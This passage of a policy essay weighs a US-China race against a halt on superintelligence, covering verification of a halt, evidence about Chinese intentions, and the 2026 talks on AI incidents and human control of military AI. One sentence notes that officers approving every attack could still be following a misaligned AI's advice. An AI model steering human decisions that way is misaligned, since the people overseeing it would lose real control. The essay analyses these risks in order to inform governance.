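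Someone who thinks alignment is impossible would want a permanent ban, while someone who thinks it will take 20 years would want a long pause. Both could support the same treaty today and disagree only about whether it should ever end.

Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if governments can't agree on limits. People who disagree about whether the leader matters could support this and several other policies:

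| Policy | Why someone who wants an American lead might support it | Why someone who wants a halt might support it |
|---|---|---|
| Better security at AI companies | It makes American methods harder to steal | Fewer groups get dangerous models |
| Tracking advanced chips | It makes smuggling harder | Inspectors need to know where the chips are |
| A channel for reporting incidents | It makes an accident less likely to start a war | Each country learns sooner that controls are failing |
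| Sharing alignment research | It reduces the danger if China leads after all | It reduces the danger whoever leads |

They are more likely to disagree about export controls. Selling China fewer chips may lengthen the American lead and slow Chinese development. But it may also convince Chinese leaders that any American proposal for a halt is another attempt to hold them back.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

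Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, calls the race story "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a book chapter. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *When the chips are down*, a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, discusses technology companies and others in the industry as power brokers in the supposed race.

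Rendall and colleagues cite both works for their claim that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. Some of the people involved probably believe what they say, while others may be exaggerating the threat. Groups with inside knowledge and something to gain from competition have exaggerated foreign threats before. An AI company's warning about China may be right, but it is therefore weaker evidence than a warning from someone with nothing to gain.

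China's public behaviour gives Ó hÉigeartaigh some support. It lacks the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. The government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI, but no date for superintelligence. China has also ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy from the United States under licence. According to AsiaOne, Bessent says this is because China is trying to develop its own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind. A government that wanted superintelligence as soon as possible would presumably buy the better chips now, though one preparing for a long race might want to stop depending on American suppliers.

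Americans are no longer the only ones talking about building superintelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a starting point and that the goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. The company had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. But Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it has commercial reasons to talk about enormous demand for it. Its plan also doesn't show that the Chinese government shares the goal.

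Chinese leaders want to compete in AI, and Victor Shih thought Xi Jinping personally wanted to win. But they could want strong companies and a modern army without believing that the first superintelligence will decide who rules the world. A secret project is possible, and public behaviour would reveal little about it. On balance, the evidence shows serious competition in AI and at least one Chinese company aiming at superintelligence, but not a national race to build it.

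The United States might be able to slow down without losing its lead, although supporters of racing often say that the only choice is between an American superintelligence and a Chinese one. Suppose China can stay six months behind the United States by copying its methods, but would need 12 years to build a superintelligence on its own. Whether the United States took three years or eight, China would finish six months later. Finishing in three years would therefore give up five years of safety research without changing which country led.

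If China could do it alone in four years, however, an American government that took eight would lose the lead to China, even if China had never tried to win a race. China's intentions are therefore only part of the answer. Knowing how fast it would advance without anyone to follow would settle the question, but nobody has measured that.

Those intentions could also change if, as Rendall and colleagues fear, American talk of a race pushes China into one. People who insist that the United States must either win or lose could then help to make that true. This may not have happened yet, since Washington has loosened its chip controls several times, which a government that thought it was in such a race would be unlikely to do.

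### How to check a halt

A halt would help only if each country could find out whether the other was keeping to it. Rendall and colleagues ask whether that is technically possible, and whether governments would accept the monitoring it required. The inspectors would have to do roughly the following:

1. **Agree on what the treaty forbids.** A limit on dangerous abilities would be closest to the purpose, but a developer could hide what its model can do. A limit on the computing power used for training would be easier to measure.
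2. **Find the chips.** Few companies make advanced chips, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could compare sales records with the chips they counted, although smuggled chips would be missing from the records.
3. **Find out what the chips are doing.** The same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need to tell the difference without seeing trade secrets or private data.
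4. **Look for hidden sites.** This would probably depend on satellites, spies and employees willing to report a violation.
5. **Discover cheating early enough to stop it.** It would be little use to prove a violation after the superintelligence existed.

The last step becomes harder as methods improve. Suppose a forbidden system needs six months of training on all of a country's chips. A government that secretly keeps 5 percent of them would need ten years to train it. If better methods make training three times as efficient every year, then after two years the hidden chips could train the system in about 13 months, and after three years in less than five.

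Rendall and colleagues likewise expect that, in the long run, better algorithms would let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. A lasting halt might therefore have to restrict research into efficient training, which needs fewer chips and is much harder to detect. During a temporary halt, researchers would have to finish the safety work before hidden projects became practical.

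Governments have often refused inspections even for weapons they had agreed to ban. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement to add them, partly to protect its companies' secrets. AI inspections would face the same objection, since a leading company's methods may be what its rivals most want to steal.

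### Why an agreement still depends on who leads

Both countries would have to stop, but the leader is closer to the danger and has more to give up, so the most important inspections would be at its companies. Employees and reporters might also reveal cheating at American companies, but outsiders can see much less of what Chinese companies do.

An American promise would be easier to check than a Chinese one but also easier to reverse. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and a president can abandon a less formal agreement, as Trump did in 2018 with the nuclear deal Obama had negotiated with Iran. Xi would face less opposition if he ordered Chinese companies to stop, and he might remain in power longer, but other countries would find it harder to tell whether the companies had obeyed.

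An American lead may make Trump more willing to talk with China without making him more willing to accept limits on AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more freedom to approve talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead.

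Experts can reasonably disagree about whether a larger US lead would make China more willing to sign an agreement. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says talks are harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. On that view, China might be more willing to negotiate if it were further behind.

The early history of nuclear weapons suggests that rivals are more likely to agree on limits when neither has a large lead. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control under the Baruch Plan but would have kept its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first, refused the plan, and tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught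 up.

The terms of an agreement to stop could matter as much as the size of the lead. If both countries froze development today, the United States would stay ahead, which China might find unacceptable. If they instead agreed to cap AI capabilities at a level above what either has reached, the United States would get there first and have to wait while China caught up. China would probably prefer that agreement, but an American government that believed the lead was vital would not. Who leads would therefore still matter in negotiating an agreement, even though the agreement is supposed to make it less important.

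### Where the talks stand

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue between the American and Chinese governments in September 2026. At their Washington summit that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House promised another exchange "by" November, and the Chinese government "in" November.

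Much of the detail was still missing. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the US and Chinese governments would each first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on to each other. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested that the November talks define severe loss of control and decide how quickly each side must report it. It also proposed consequences for a government that failed to report.

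Bessent stated more modest aims in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argued that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

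Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

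Even perfect compliance would not prevent loss of control, because an officer could approve every attack and still be following the advice of a misaligned AI. In a related warning, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments set clear limits.

The officials' next round of talks was scheduled for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The date was announced beforehand, so this doesn't confirm that the talks took place. The presidents had discussed AI in Shenzhen by then, but a conversation between leaders doesn't replace an agreement between officials on which incidents to report and whom to call.

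Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, and China threatened countermeasures. But in early December a senior Pentagon official, Elbridge Colby, said that Washington was not "pursuing the strangulation of China". The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) also reports that the two armed forces had held talks in November on crisis communication and avoiding dangerous encounters. These talks could make an accident less likely to start a war, but they put no limit on AI development.

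Calls for limits continued inside the United States. Amodei and Altman had spoken in September of pacing AI development. On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. He wanted researchers to depart from the "default path" but did not ask for a halt in the passages that VOA quotes. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded to his essay by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

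Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). These positions make a treaty unlikely for now, and Chan considers an arms-control agreement on AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump and Xi planned to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also had to discuss tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
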